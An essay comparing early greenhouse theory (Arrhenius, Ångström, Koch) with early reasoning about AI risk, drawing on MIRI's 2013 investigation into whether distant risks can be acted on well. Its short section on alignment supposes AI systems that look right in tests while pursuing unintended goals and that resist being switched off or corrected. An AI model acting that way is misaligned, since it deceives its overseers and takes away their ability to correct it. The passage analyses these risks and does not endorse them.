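# Right about the mechanism, wrong about the advice: what greenhouse theory teaches about acting on AI risk arguments

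## The question and the background it needs

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that carbon dioxide in the air warms the Earth, and that more of it would warm the Earth further. He was right about the mechanism, but he expected the warming to come far more slowly than it has and to benefit people. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, took up his case because its own staff also had a theory about something decades away and were proposing to act on it. If Arrhenius could be right about the physics and wrong about what it meant for people, those analyzing AI risk early on might find a real danger and still recommend something harmful.

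### The 2013 project

The project grew out of a question from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who asked how people should act on the conclusion that AI systems might not be friendly to humans, given how little anyone knows about AI. On 15 June 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, asked Jonah Sinick to help him build the strongest version of the objection in Aaronson's question. Sinick, a researcher, had earlier published an email exchange with the charity evaluator GiveWell about insecticide-treated nets, and he and Muehlhauser agreed in advance to publish their emails too. *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Muehlhauser and Sinick 2013) contains their emails from June to August.

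Aaronson's own doubt was narrower. He thought AI was probably several centuries away, and he told Muehlhauser that his view of the most pressing tasks would almost certainly change if he thought it had a real chance of arriving within a few decades. (By April 2023 he was spending a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety, according to Filan (2023).) Muehlhauser wanted an answer to the harder question of how anybody can know now what to do about AI if it is somewhat likely to arrive in the second half of this century.

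MIRI's choice of work depended on the answer. Muehlhauser suspected that there were many weak historical reasons to think that narrowly targeted action on a distant event seldom helps and sometimes backfires. If so, he wrote, that would count against MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's mathematical research on AI with goals that are good for humans, and in favour of broad measures such as better decision-making institutions.

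The two men listed cases in which people had predicted something ten or more years ahead and acted on the prediction. The list included Arrhenius and China's one-child policy, and Sinick (2013), in a post also called *Can we know what to do about AI?*, asked readers of the forum LessWrong for more cases. One reader answered that many of these cases are famous for their prescience or their impact, so a ratio of successes to failures would be almost meaningless. Sinick thought "meaningless" was too strong, and he planned to do more than count successes and failures.

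Sinick dropped most of the list quickly, sometimes on a judgement that others would dispute. The physicist Leo Szilard had patented the nuclear chain reaction in the 1930s and arranged for the British to keep the patent secret. Sinick set this example aside because the destructive potential seemed obvious to him. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*, a later list from a group that studies the future of AI, rates the patent a reasonably good parallel to work on AI risk, because nobody had yet discovered nuclear fission and most other scientists took little interest for at least five years.

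Three cases remained, and MIRI published findings on them with the warning that it could not yet draw confident conclusions about its main questions.

The first concerned Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener feared that automation would put great numbers of people out of work. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950, he wrote that the coming unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke". He had already told the head of the American car workers' union to expect a critical situation in ten to twenty years, in a letter now online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949). He had just refused to advise a large company on such machinery. On the strength of this forecast, he offered to loyally support the union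 in either of two opposite actions. It could help to produce the machines and keep the profits for labour, or it could try to suppress the idea completely.

Sinick (2013), in *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, judged this naive. American unemployment was around 6% when Wiener was writing and around 7% in later decades, compared with 20% in the Great Depression. Wiener had relied on one argument that felt strong, that employers dismiss workers when machines do the work. He had overlooked how markets adjust when one product takes less labour, as some people move to making others. The collapse has still not happened, and Carbonaro (2026), in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*, gives an unemployment rate of 4.0% for November 2026.

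One of Sinick's readers pointed out that Wiener had in mind machines that replace ordinary human judgement, and that up to 2013 machines had mostly replaced human limbs. This is a good objection. Wiener's ten to twenty years was wrong on any reading, but machines that can do much of an average office worker's thinking are only a few years old, so the mechanism has had little time to operate. MIRI's other complaint, that Wiener seemed not to have revised his views much as evidence came in, is weaker still. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades?*, a reader asked what evidence Wiener had ignored, and Sinick conceded that he might not have had good reasons for the remark. Wiener had also reported a change of mind. In the revised edition of his book, he wrote that two large meetings with business managers had left him less pessimistic.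 But the change was in his opinion of the managers, and the same page still contains his forecast of mass unemployment.

In the second case, Sinick reversed himself. In 1972 Donella Meadows and three co-authors published *The Limits to Growth*, a study based on a computer model. Hayes (2012), in *The Limits to Growth and the limits to computer modeling*, lists the model's main parts as population, agriculture, industry, resources and pollution. Sinick began from the book's reputation, and within a week he had written that the project was doomed from the start. His reasons were that none of the authors was older than about 31, only one had a strong record, and they seemed to have missed the obvious point that people switch to substitutes when a resource grows scarce. He noted that MIRI's team was similarly young and inexperienced, and he declared the investigation complete.

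Muehlhauser asked whether the analysis was actually wrong. Sinick then read most of *The Limits to Growth*, and on 7 July he withdrew his verdict. The book discusses substitution at length in its fourth chapter. Its main claim was conditional: if growth in population, industry, pollution and resource use continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, and a sudden decline would probably follow. *Notes on "The Limits to Growth" and surrounding material* (Sinick, 2013) adds that both critics and sympathisers had misrepresented the book, and that it made no policy recommendations.

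Arrhenius did not get that second reading. Sinick wrote on 25 June that he would study the case in depth, but the notes he posted on 10 July still took their facts from Wikipedia, and he told readers he had "not vetted" the material. According to those notes, scientists still use Arrhenius's equation for how temperature depends on carbon dioxide, but he greatly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels because he did not realise how widespread their use would become. He also thought the warming would benefit humanity, whereas it now appears to do harm on balance.

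Sinick concluded from this that if people had burned more fuel in the following years to bring about the benefits Arrhenius expected, they would have done more harm than good. This is what makes the case interesting, and MIRI repeated the point among its main findings.

Nobody burned more fuel to bring about the pleasant warming Arrhenius predicted, and most people ignored his predictions, so the harm is hypothetical. Sinick also supplied the step from "warming will be pleasant" to "burn more coal"; he cited no passage in which Arrhenius advised it. He thought Arrhenius had mostly left out the indirect effects of extra carbon dioxide on temperature, but Arrhenius allowed for the additional water vapour in warmer air. Sinick mentioned two objections to the theory, one from the physicist Knut Ångström and one about how much of the gas the oceans could absorb, but didn't find out whether either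 was reasonable at the time. He was inclined to discount Ångström because Arrhenius seemed the more accomplished scientist, though similar reasoning from credentials had just misled him about *The Limits to Growth*. The case needs a fuller study than he gave it. If the objections were reasonable, the people who ignored Arrhenius may have been sensible to do so.

### From a theory to advice

An argument from a theory to advice has four links. The mechanism is the causal process, such as carbon dioxide trapping heat. Size and pace are how large the effect will be and how soon it will come. Value is whether the result is good or bad. Action is what people should do about it.

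Suppose a woman has a damp cellar. She correctly works out that opening its windows in June will let in warm air and heat the cellar, which she expects to take all summer. She also assumes that a warmer cellar will be drier, so she leaves the windows open and plans to check again in September. But moisture from the summer air condenses on the cold walls, and by July the cellar has mould. Daily temperature readings would have supported her theory about the warming, and being more confident in it would only have led her to open the windows sooner.

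Her plan was a wrong-signed recommendation, which is advice that, if followed, worsens the outcome it was meant to improve. If she had only overestimated how much the air would warm the cellar, opening the windows might have been wasted effort. But she was wrong about whether the warming would help, so the more effort she put in, the more mould grew.

The distinction also bears on a common reply to doubts about acting early. MIRI's *Take Action*, a page of advice for the public, warns against assuming that it is best to do nothing when a situation is uncertain. It argues by comparison that engineers who are highly uncertain whether their bridge will collapse should not run vehicles over it. The comparison supports holding back when everyone can see which choice is cautious. It is less useful to someone in Reuther's position, who must choose between building the machines and suppressing them.

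### How carbon dioxide warms the Earth

Sunlight passes through the air fairly easily. The land and sea absorb much of it, warm up, and give off energy as infrared radiation, which is invisible but can be felt as heat near a hot stove. Over the long run, the planet must send out as much energy as it takes in. If it sends out less, it warms. Warmer bodies radiate more, so the planet keeps warming until the two amounts are equal again.

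Nitrogen and oxygen, which make up nearly all of dry air, let infrared through. Water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb part of it and radiate energy in all directions, including back down, so the surface has to be warmer for the planet to lose as much energy as it receives from the Sun. Without any gases that absorb infrared, and with everything else the same, the average surface temperature would be about −18°C instead of around 15°C.

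Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in average surface temperature when the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. Scientists count in doublings because each one adds roughly the same warming. Going from 280 parts per million to 560 has about the same effect as going from 560 to 1,120. If S is the sensitivity, and the concentration rises from C₀ to C, the eventual warming is about S × log₂(C/C₀). The full rise is delayed because the deep ocean takes centuries to warm.

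Most of the uncertainty about S comes from feedbacks, which are changes caused by warming that in turn increase or reduce the warming. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Melting snow and ice uncover darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight. Without feedbacks, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the surface by about 1.2°C. If each degree of warming causes a further fraction f of a degree, which causes its own further fraction, and so on, the total warming is 1.2/(1 − f), as long as f is below one. With f at 0.6 the total is 3°C, and with f at 0.7 it is 4°C, so a small mistake about feedbacks makes a large difference to the estimate of S.

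Greenhouse theory does not determine when atmospheric carbon dioxide will double. That depends on how much fuel people burn and how much of the gas oceans and plants absorb, so a physicist could have the whole theory right and still get the date wrong by centuries.

### Alignment and alignment arguments

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. This is difficult partly because developers don't write a modern system's aims into it directly. They train it, adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well on a measure that is only a proxy for what they want. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described the gap between the measure and what people want long before such systems existed. He wrote that if a machine runs a bottle factory for maximum output, the owner may go bankrupt with a mountain of unsold bottles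 before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also wrote that a machine that learns war from war games could win on points at the cost of the nation's survival. He warned that people who use a machine too fast for them to interfere with had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire".

An alignment argument is an argument that capable AI systems may cause serious harm by pursuing unintended goals. It usually starts from the claim that training can leave a system with a goal its developers did not intend, even though its behaviour looks right in tests. A system that plans well will pursue that goal well, and a great many goals are easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off or corrected. If the system is capable enough, people may notice too late to stop it. Critics dispute each of these steps, and people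 who accept them all still disagree about how likely the harm is. Of the four links, the argument supplies the mechanism and a judgement of value. Because the harm is part of the claim, there is no exact counterpart to Arrhenius's mistake of welcoming the effect. The argument leaves open how soon such systems will arrive and what anyone should do about them. Some people who accept the mechanism conclude that careful developers should build the most capable systems first, while others conclude that nobody should build them yet.

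## Arrhenius: a sound calculation and a welcome for warming

In their emails, Muehlhauser and Sinick left open how much confidence Arrhenius could justifiably have had, given the information available in his time. He could be fairly sure that more carbon dioxide would warm the ground, but much less sure by how much. He was trying to explain the ice ages, not to make a forecast, so he had little interest in how soon the warming would happen.

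### The ice ages and the moon

Geologists of the 1890s knew that ice had once covered Scandinavia, most of Britain and a large part of North America, and that before the ice the Arctic had been some 8 or 9°C warmer than in their time. They could not agree on a cause. *Arrhenius' 1896 Model of the Greenhouse Effect in Context* (Crawford, 1997) describes a lively debate in 1893 at the Stockholm Physics Society, which Arrhenius had founded after he began teaching in the city in 1891. Members gave little credence to James Croll's theory that changes in the Earth's orbit had caused the glaciation. One geologist, Gerard De Geer, attributed the ice to a rise in the land. Another, Arvid Högbom, objected that such a drastic change would have ruled out the mild periods between glaciations.

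Högbom had been working out where carbon dioxide comes from and where it goes. At the end of 1894, probably after hearing Högbom lecture, Arrhenius had the idea that changes in the amount of the gas had caused the changes in climate. The British physicist John Tyndall had already measured how carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb infrared, and in 1861 he suggested that changes in such gases might account for every change of climate the geologists had found. Tyndall wrote that only the extent of the effect remained doubtful, and Arrhenius set out to calculate it.

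To do that, he had to know how much of the heat leaving the ground a given quantity of carbon dioxide stops. The direct method was to pass heat from a body at 15°C through measured amounts of carbon dioxide and water vapour. Nobody had done this, and Arrhenius explained in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air* (1896) that he could not afford the apparatus, so he used moonlight instead. ("Carbonic acid" was then the usual name for carbon dioxide.)

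Samuel Langley, an American astronomer, measured the heat from the full moon from 1885 to 1887, splitting it by wavelength into 21 bands. The moon's surface is close enough in temperature to the Earth's that it gives off similar radiation. When the moon is low, its rays pass through more air and therefore more carbon dioxide, and on damp nights they pass through more water vapour. Arrhenius could therefore compare observations to work out how much each gas absorbed in each band.

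The data were poor. Langley's average reading in September 1886 was less than half that of the previous autumn and winter, perhaps because of haze too thin to see, and Arrhenius multiplied the readings from some periods by as much as 2.31 to make them comparable. Three of his 42 results then implied that a gas had strengthened the rays passing through it, which is impossible, so he set those to zero. He reasonably argued that if the whole set were worthless, nearly half of the results should have been impossible, and only three were. Still, Crawford notes that Langley himself had warned that his investigation yielded "no conclusion which we are absolutely sure of".

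Arrhenius next worked out a heat budget, treating the air as a single layer that absorbs a fraction β of the heat rising from the ground and radiates both upwards and downwards. The ground and the air must each lose as much heat as they gain. If the ground absorbs all the sunlight reaching it, the fourth power of its temperature, measured from absolute zero, is proportional to 1/(2 − β). He put β at about 0.785 on average. Raising β by 0.01 from that value warms the ground by about 0.6°C, so even a small error in β greatly affects the calculated temperature.

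Arrhenius knew that air is colder higher up and that clouds cover about half the sky. Allowing for the cold upper air raised the calculated warming of land under clear skies by more than half, while allowing for clouds lowered the average a good deal. Together the corrections nearly cancelled, giving a factor of 0.979, so he went back to the simple formula.

He then accounted for water vapour, the feedback that Sinick had overlooked. He first calculated how much the gas would warm a place if the water vapour there stayed the same. Next he assumed that relative humidity would not change, so warmer air would hold more vapour in proportion to its greater capacity. He worked out the new amount of vapour and recalculated the absorption and temperature. One repetition was usually enough. In *Worlds in the Making*, a book for general readers, Arrhenius (1908) estimated that removing all the carbon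 dioxide from the air would cool the surface by about 21°C, and that the resulting loss of water vapour would cool it by almost as much again.

Arrhenius's calculation kept clouds fixed, along with the heat that winds and ocean currents carry. He recognised that retreating snow would add to the warming, but he treated this as secondary and left it out of his main table.

Arrhenius did the sums by hand for every tenth parallel from 70° north to 60° south, for four seasons and five levels of carbon dioxide. Crawford cites an estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 separate calculations. At the end of 1895 he complained to a friend that it was "unbelievable that so trifling a matter has cost me a full year".

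### Five or six degrees, then four

In Arrhenius's table, doubling the carbon dioxide warmed the ground by 4.9 to 6.1°C, depending on latitude, with the least warming near the equator. Raising the level by half warmed it by roughly 3.4°C, and cutting the level by a third cooled it by about as much. He found that a second 3.4°C of warming would require raising the level by about another 1.5 times, to about 2.25 times the present amount. This is the modern rule that warming equals S × log₂(C/C₀), where C/C₀ is the ratio of the new carbon dioxide level to the original and S is the warming per doubling, here about 5.8°C. Arrhenius said the rule held only over the range he had examined.

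Arrhenius's calculation gave him the result he wanted. Carbon dioxide would have had to fall to between 55% and 62% of its level in his day to cause an ice age 4 to 5°C colder, and to be 2.5 to 3 times that level to cause the warm Arctic that came before the ice. Not all of his colleagues were persuaded, and by May 1895 even Högbom had come to prefer the theory that the poles had moved.

Carbon dioxide has not yet doubled, so nobody can check his figure directly. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave a best estimate of 3°C for climate sensitivity. It judged 2.5 to 4°C likely and 2 to 5°C very likely. Most of the figures in the 1896 table are above 5°C. Based on newer measurements of absorption, Arrhenius used 4°C for each doubling in 1908, which is at the top of the likely range.

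Arrhenius had half expected his first figure to be too high. Langley's readings covered only a modest range of carbon dioxide, so Arrhenius had to extrapolate to a doubling, and he wrote that the formula he used "without doubt" gave slightly too much warming. A fair summary of his position in 1896 is that each doubling of carbon dioxide warms the ground by several degrees, a figure that could easily be off by a factor of two. The direction of the effect was much more certain than its size. Adding carbon dioxide would fail to warm the ground only if the gas already absorbed all the radiation it could, as Ångström soon argued.

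### How soon

Arrhenius's 1896 paper includes several pages he translated from his friend Högbom, who estimated that people were burning 500 million tons of coal a year and so adding about a thousandth to the carbon dioxide in the air. Högbom reckoned that this addition roughly made up for what the weathering of rocks removed, and he considered it temporary. He also doubted that the level would ever double, according to the American Institute of Physics' online history *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026). Arrhenius did not include the passage as a warning about factories. He needed it to show that the amount of carbon dioxide in the air could vary enough to produce ice ages.

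Arrhenius made a forecast in a popular lecture in Stockholm in February 1896. Crawford reports it as a doubling of carbon dioxide that would warm the Earth by 3 to 4°C and would take 3,000 years if the Earth were all land, but 500 years with oceans. Those periods can't be right, because oceans absorb carbon dioxide and so delay the rise. The numbers would be consistent if the periods were swapped and carbon dioxide rose by half instead of doubling. If a thousandth of the amount in the air were added each year, carbon dioxide would rise by half in 500 years if all of it stayed in the air, or in 3,000 years if the sea absorbed five sixths of it, as Arrhenius estimated. His table gives 3 to 4°C of warming for a rise of that size.

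The slip may have made Arrhenius look better. In an early draft of another paper, Muehlhauser and a colleague cited Crawford to credit Arrhenius with predicting the warming from a doubling to within 2°C, but they cut the paragraph because they had not had time to check it. His 1908 figure is that close to the modern best estimate, but the 5 to 6°C he published in 1896 is not.

By 1908 Arrhenius had newer figures for coal. People had burned about 900 million tons in 1904, enough to raise the carbon dioxide in the air by one part in 700, though the sea absorbed about five-sixths of the gas produced. He concluded that industry might change the level "to a noticeable degree in the course of a few centuries".

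He gave no date for a doubling there, but we can work one out from his figures. If people add 1/700 each year and a sixth of it stays in the air, the level rises by 1/4,200 a year, and at that rate it doubles in 4,200 years. But coal burning was growing. In a footnote he listed 510 million tons for 1890, 550 million for 1894, 690 million for 1899 and 890 million for 1904, which is growth of about 4% a year. If the first year's burning raises the level by a fraction a, and burning then grows at a rate g, the level doubles after t = ln(1 + g/a)/g years. With a at 1/4,200 and g at 0.04, that is about 130 years, which puts the doubling in the 2030s.

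| Growth in coal use after 1904 | Share the sea takes up | Years until carbon dioxide doubles |
|---|---|---|
| None | Five-sixths | 4,200 |
| None | Nothing | 700 |
| 2% a year | Five-sixths | about 220 |
| 4% a year | Five-sixths | about 130 |
| 4% a year | Nothing | about 85 |

If the sea absorbs five-sixths of the carbon dioxide, it delays the buildup in the air by 3,500 years when burning stays constant, but by only 45 years when burning grows 4% a year. The delay is shorter because steady growth puts most of the burning into the last few decades.

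It would be unfair to blame Arrhenius for not publishing the 130-year figure. Growth of 4% a year for that long means burning about 150 billion tons of coal in the final year, some 170 times as much as in 1904, and a careful person in 1908 might well have refused to believe it. The growth in his footnote was also uneven, at about 2% a year in the early 1890s and 5% after 1899. Yet he called the increase rapid and wrote that carbon dioxide would rise faster still if it continued. Sinick was right that Arrhenius did not foresee how far fossil fuels would spread, but Arrhenius had the growth figures and did not project them forward.

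Arrhenius took the air to be 0.03% carbon dioxide, or 300 parts per million. Burning at the 1904 rate would have raised that to about 309 by 2024, and burning that grew by 4% a year would have raised it to about 515. The actual average for 2024 fell between the two, at about 423 as measured by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and the level has been rising by two or three parts per million a year.

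The calculation with growth comes closer, though partly by luck. Fuel use grew more slowly than 4% a year, but the sea took up less than Arrhenius allowed. The American Institute of Physics describes his figure of five-sixths as roughly true only over many thousands of years, and considers a doubling possible as soon as the late 21st century. Arrhenius expected a noticeable change within a few centuries, but the American chemist Charles Keeling was measuring a fast rise by the early 1960s, little more than fifty years after the book came out.

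### Consolation and alarm

In the same chapter of his 1908 book, Arrhenius asked whether a new ice age would one day drive people out of the temperate countries and into Africa. "There does not appear to be much ground for such an apprehension," he answered. Coal burning was already enough to raise carbon dioxide perceptibly, and volcanoes, which also give off the gas, seemed to be growing more violent. He also noted that the air over the sea held about a tenth less carbon dioxide than the air over land, so the sea was apparently still absorbing the gas after a recent rise.

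He then offered "a kind of consolation" to people who complained that their generation was wasting the world's coal, and to people frightened by eruptions such as Krakatoa in 1883 and Martinique in 1902. Thanks to the extra carbon dioxide, he wrote, "we may hope to enjoy ages with more equable and better climates", especially in the colder regions, and the Earth would produce far larger crops for a growing population. In his 1896 lecture he had likewise looked forward to descendants living "under a warmer sky".

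Arrhenius had scientific reasons for these hopes. In his calculations, extra carbon dioxide reduced the differences in temperature between regions and between day and night. For crops, he relied on the Polish botanist Emil Godlewski, who had found in 1872 that certain plants take up carbon dioxide in proportion to the amount in the air. Arrhenius reasoned that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would double their uptake and that 4°C of warming would multiply it by a further 1.5 or so, so plants would absorb three times as much.

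Arrhenius did not urge anyone to burn more coal. He was consoling his readers about something that was going to happen anyway, and he offered the same comfort about volcanoes, which nobody can control. He did not defend the waste of coal, but accepted it as an evil with some good mixed in. In terms of the four links, he had a mechanism, a size, a vague idea of the pace and a favourable judgement of value, but he did not go on to recommend an action.

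The German chemist Walther Nernst went further than Arrhenius and imagined setting fire to useless coal seams to warm the climate. Sinick's hypothetical about burning extra fuel fits Nernst's idea better than anything in *Worlds in the Making*.

Some American newspapers had presented the same theory as a threat. On 15 October 1902 the *Selma Morning Times*, in Alabama, printed a short notice headed "Hint to Coal Consumers", which the Zinn Education Project's *Oct. 15, 1902* reproduces. According to the notice, a Swedish professor named "Svend Arrhenius" had "a new theory of the extinction of the human race". The theory was that burning coal was gradually warming the air, and that in "a few cycles of 10,000 years" the Earth would bake at close to the boiling point. The News-Herald in Morganton, North Carolina, printed the same words eight days later as *Hint to Coal Consumers* (1902), so editors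 were probably copying the item from one another or from a common supplier.

Arrhenius's theory does not lead to boiling. Even at his 1896 sensitivity, warming from 15°C to nearly 100°C would take about 15 doublings of carbon dioxide, if his rule held that far outside its range. The air would then hold some 30,000 times as much carbon dioxide as in his day, or about nine times as much gas as the whole atmosphere contains. The American Institute of Physics puts the carbon in all readily reachable fossil fuel at about ten times the amount in the air. If people burned all of it and none of the gas left the air, the carbon dioxide level would go through between three and four doublings.

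The anonymous writer in Selma roughly understood the mechanism but got the size of the warming absurdly wrong. The writer also thought the warming was bad, and the heading at least hinted that people should burn less coal. A householder who burned less coal as a result would have been relying on much worse science than a reader of *Worlds in the Making*, but would still have pushed the climate in what now looks like the better direction.

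## The objection that carbon dioxide's absorption was already saturated

In 1900 Knut Ångström, the professor of physics at Uppsala, argued that the carbon dioxide in the air already absorbed nearly all the radiation it could, a state called saturation, so adding more would change almost nothing. If he was right, Arrhenius's theory failed at its first step, the mechanism, and it didn't matter how fast people burned coal.

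### Koch's tube

Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared only in certain wavelength bands. The most important band for the heat leaving the Earth lies near 15 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), where two German physicists had recently found strong absorption. Ångström (1900), in *Ueber die Bedeutung des Wasserdampfes und der Kohlensäure bei der Absorption*, compared the width of the bands with the radiation that bodies give off at various temperatures. He estimated that carbon dioxide could absorb at most about 16% of the Earth's radiation, however much of the gas there was.

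He then needed to know how much gas it took to get close to that limit. His assistant, J. Koch, filled a 30 cm tube with carbon dioxide at about atmospheric pressure and sent radiation from a black body at 100°C through it. The gas absorbed about 10%. Koch lowered the pressure by a third, which removed a third of the gas, and reported that the absorption changed by at most 0.4% of the total radiation. Ångström concluded that 30 cm of the gas was already enough to absorb nearly as much as carbon dioxide could. He thought the carbon dioxide in the air would have to fall below a fifth of its existing level before the absorption changed much.

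The tube held only about an eighth as much carbon dioxide as a column of air of the same width reaching to the top of the atmosphere. This seemed to strengthen the argument, because if so little gas nearly saturated the absorption, the whole atmosphere must hold far more than was needed to saturate it.

The climate physicist Raymond Pierrehumbert recalculated the experiment from modern measurements in *Part II: What Ångström didn't know* (2007). He found that Koch's 10% for the full tube was about right, but that removing a third of the gas should have changed the absorption by about 1%, not 0.4%. He thinks the more serious mistake was to test such a narrow range. The first centimetre of gas removes the wavelengths that carbon dioxide absorbs most strongly, and after that the absorption continues to grow slowly. If Koch had compared a 10 cm tube with a 1 m tube, he could probably have found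 the correct law with the instruments he had.

Even a 0.4% change in absorption would have some effect on temperature. In Arrhenius's one-layer formula, absorbing an extra 1% of the ground's radiation warms the ground by about 0.6°C. At that rate, each doubling of carbon dioxide would cause up to about 0.4°C of warming using Koch's upper limit, or about 1°C using the corrected figure, before counting any added warming from extra water vapour. The conversion is rough because Koch's radiation source was much hotter than the ground, but it shows that Ångström treated the small effect he had found as no effect.

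Ångström's criticism of Arrhenius's data was better founded. Moonlight is so weak that Langley had to let in a wide slice of the spectrum, which blurred neighbouring wavelengths. Arrhenius tried to use these readings to separate two gases whose bands overlap, and he found carbon dioxide absorbing across most of the infrared, whereas direct measurements showed only three bands. On his figures, carbon dioxide alone would stop about 60% of the Earth's radiation even in the driest air, and Ångström was right that this was far too much.

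### Water vapour, and a closed question

The other half of the objection concerned water vapour, which is much more abundant in the air than carbon dioxide. On the instruments of the time, the absorption bands of the two gases seemed to overlap entirely. If water vapour already blocked those wavelengths, adding carbon dioxide would make no difference, even if its own absorption was not saturated. According to the American Institute of Physics, scientists found this argument even more persuasive than Koch's tube experiment.

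It rested on less evidence. Ångström wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had measured how much radiation from a cool source is absorbed by layers of water vapour of different thicknesses. Very and Abbe (1901), in *Knut Angstrom on Atmospheric Absorption*, a notice in the American journal *Monthly Weather Review*, pointed out that he had given no figure for this absorption. They also told geologists who had adopted Arrhenius's views that his hypothesis "evidently fails".

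One of those geologists was the American Thomas Chamberlin. In 1897, as the historian James Fleming describes, Chamberlin had outlined his own theory that carbon dioxide, together with water vapour, made the ice sheets advance and retreat. After Ångström's paper, he decided that Arrhenius had been proved wrong and turned to other questions. Wishful thinking can't explain that decision, since the objection also counted against his own theory.

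A competent scientist in 1901 had good reason to side with Ångström, because Ångström had measured carbon dioxide's absorption in a tube, while Arrhenius had inferred it from moonlight. Few people had reason to look further. *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming* (Weart, 1997) describes climatology before the 1950s as a minor branch of meteorology whose members mostly compiled weather statistics. Physicists who worked on infrared studied the positions of spectral lines, which revealed molecular structure, and seldom measured how strongly the lines absorbed. When the English engineer Guy Callendar revived the theory in 1938, he had to use absorption data from 1905 and 1911.

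People became very certain of the objection without new evidence, which is harder to excuse. In 1941 a publication of the US Weather Bureau called the masking by water vapour a "fatal blow" to the theory. Ten years later the climatologist C. E. P. Brooks still treated the matter as closed. He wrote in the *Compendium of Meteorology*, the American Meteorological Society's survey of its field, that scientists had abandoned the theory when they found that water vapour absorbs all the long-wave radiation that carbon dioxide does.

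### Where the heat escapes

Ångström treated the atmosphere as a single slab, like the gas in the tube, and asked how much radiation got through it. But air that absorbs radiation warms up and emits radiation of its own. Weart and Pierrehumbert (2007) explain the mistake in *A Saturated Gassy Argument* by following the heat up through the layers of the atmosphere.

At a wavelength where the lower air is completely opaque, radiation from the ground travels only a short way before carbon dioxide absorbs it. The air there radiates up and down, and the air above absorbs part of that and radiates again, so energy moves upwards. The air thins with height until so little gas remains overhead that most of the upward radiation escapes to space. The temperature at this escape level determines how much energy the planet loses at that wavelength.

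Adding carbon dioxide puts more gas above the old escape level, which blocks some of the radiation from that level, so the escape level moves higher. Up to the stratosphere, higher air is colder, and colder air radiates less, so the planet loses less energy than it receives from the Sun. It warms until the new escape level is about as warm as the old one was. Rising and sinking air links the temperatures of the layers below, so the ground warms too. This happens whether or not the air near the ground could absorb any more radiation.

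The Earth absorbs an average of about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre of its surface. A black body at absolute temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, so it radiates 240 watts per square metre at 255 kelvin, or −18°C. Air cools by roughly 6.5°C for each kilometre above the ground, so it reaches that temperature about 5 km up, which is the average escape level.

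Doubling carbon dioxide reduces the outgoing radiation by about 3.7 watts per square metre before anything has warmed. One degree of warming at 255 kelvin increases the radiation by 4σT³:

4 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 255³ ≈ 3.8 watts per square metre

The planet must therefore warm by 3.7/3.8, or about 1°C, to restore the balance. At 6.5°C per kilometre, this corresponds to a rise of about 150 metres in the escape level. The usual figure without feedbacks, 1.2°C, is a little higher because the Earth doesn't radiate from a single level.

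Ångström was also wrong that the bands were full. Pierrehumbert finds that at the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide, only the wavelengths between about 13.5 and 17 microns were saturated. The gas absorbs more weakly on either side of this range, and adding more of it makes further wavelengths opaque. He calculates that even ten thousand times as much carbon dioxide would not saturate the air's absorption.

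Koch was still right that absorption grows slowly as carbon dioxide is added, because the wavelengths that still get through are the ones the gas absorbs poorly. The strength of absorption drops by roughly the same factor with each step in wavelength away from the centre of the band, so each doubling of the gas widens the opaque range by about the same amount and causes about the same warming. Pierrehumbert calculates that a doubling would warm the Earth by about 50°C if carbon dioxide absorbed equally at all wavelengths.

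The water vapour objection fails for a similar reason. Most water vapour is in the warm lower air, because cold air can hold very little. Carbon dioxide is mixed almost evenly to great heights, so it matters more higher up, where the air is drier.

Ångström came close to seeing some of this. On his last page he wrote that with less carbon dioxide it would take a thicker layer of air to complete the absorption, so the heat would be spread a little more through the atmosphere. The American meteorologist W. J. Humphreys recognised in 1920 that doubling the amount of carbon dioxide would change where in the air absorption took place. Neither man traced this change to the top of the atmosphere, where it affects how much heat the planet loses.

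### Fifty years of replies

Arrhenius answered within months, in *Ueber die Wärmeabsorption durch Kohlensäure* (1901). He attacked Koch's measurement and argued that absorption in the upper air was important, that this air was very dry, and that the absorption bands of carbon dioxide and water vapor did not completely overlap. These arguments were largely right. The American Institute of Physics says that other scientists seem not to have noticed or understood the paper, but people in the German-speaking world argued over it for twelve years.

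One of his complaints was that a body at 100°C gives off shorter wavelengths than the ground does. In his own experiments, which he described again in *Die physikalischen Grundlagen der Kohlensäuretheorie der Klimaveränderungen* (1909), he used a body at room temperature facing one at −80°C, much as the ground faces the cold upper air. He found that absorption kept rising as he added carbon dioxide, even beyond the amount in the atmosphere, and could exceed 30%.

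Koch replied that a given amount of carbon dioxide absorbs more when compressed, as in Arrhenius's tube, than at its very low pressure in the air. In 1908 Ångström found that absorption depends on the total pressure of all the gases present, not on the pressure of the carbon dioxide alone. Each side used this result to identify a real fault in the other's evidence. In *Widerlegung der physikalischen Einwände gegen die Kohlensäuretheorie* (1913), Arrhenius said that it refuted Koch's argument, because the rest of the air presses on carbon dioxide too. The Marburg geologist Emanuel Kayser said that it invalidated Arrhenius's experiments. Arrhenius had added gas by raising the pressure, whereas burning coal hardly changes atmospheric pressure.

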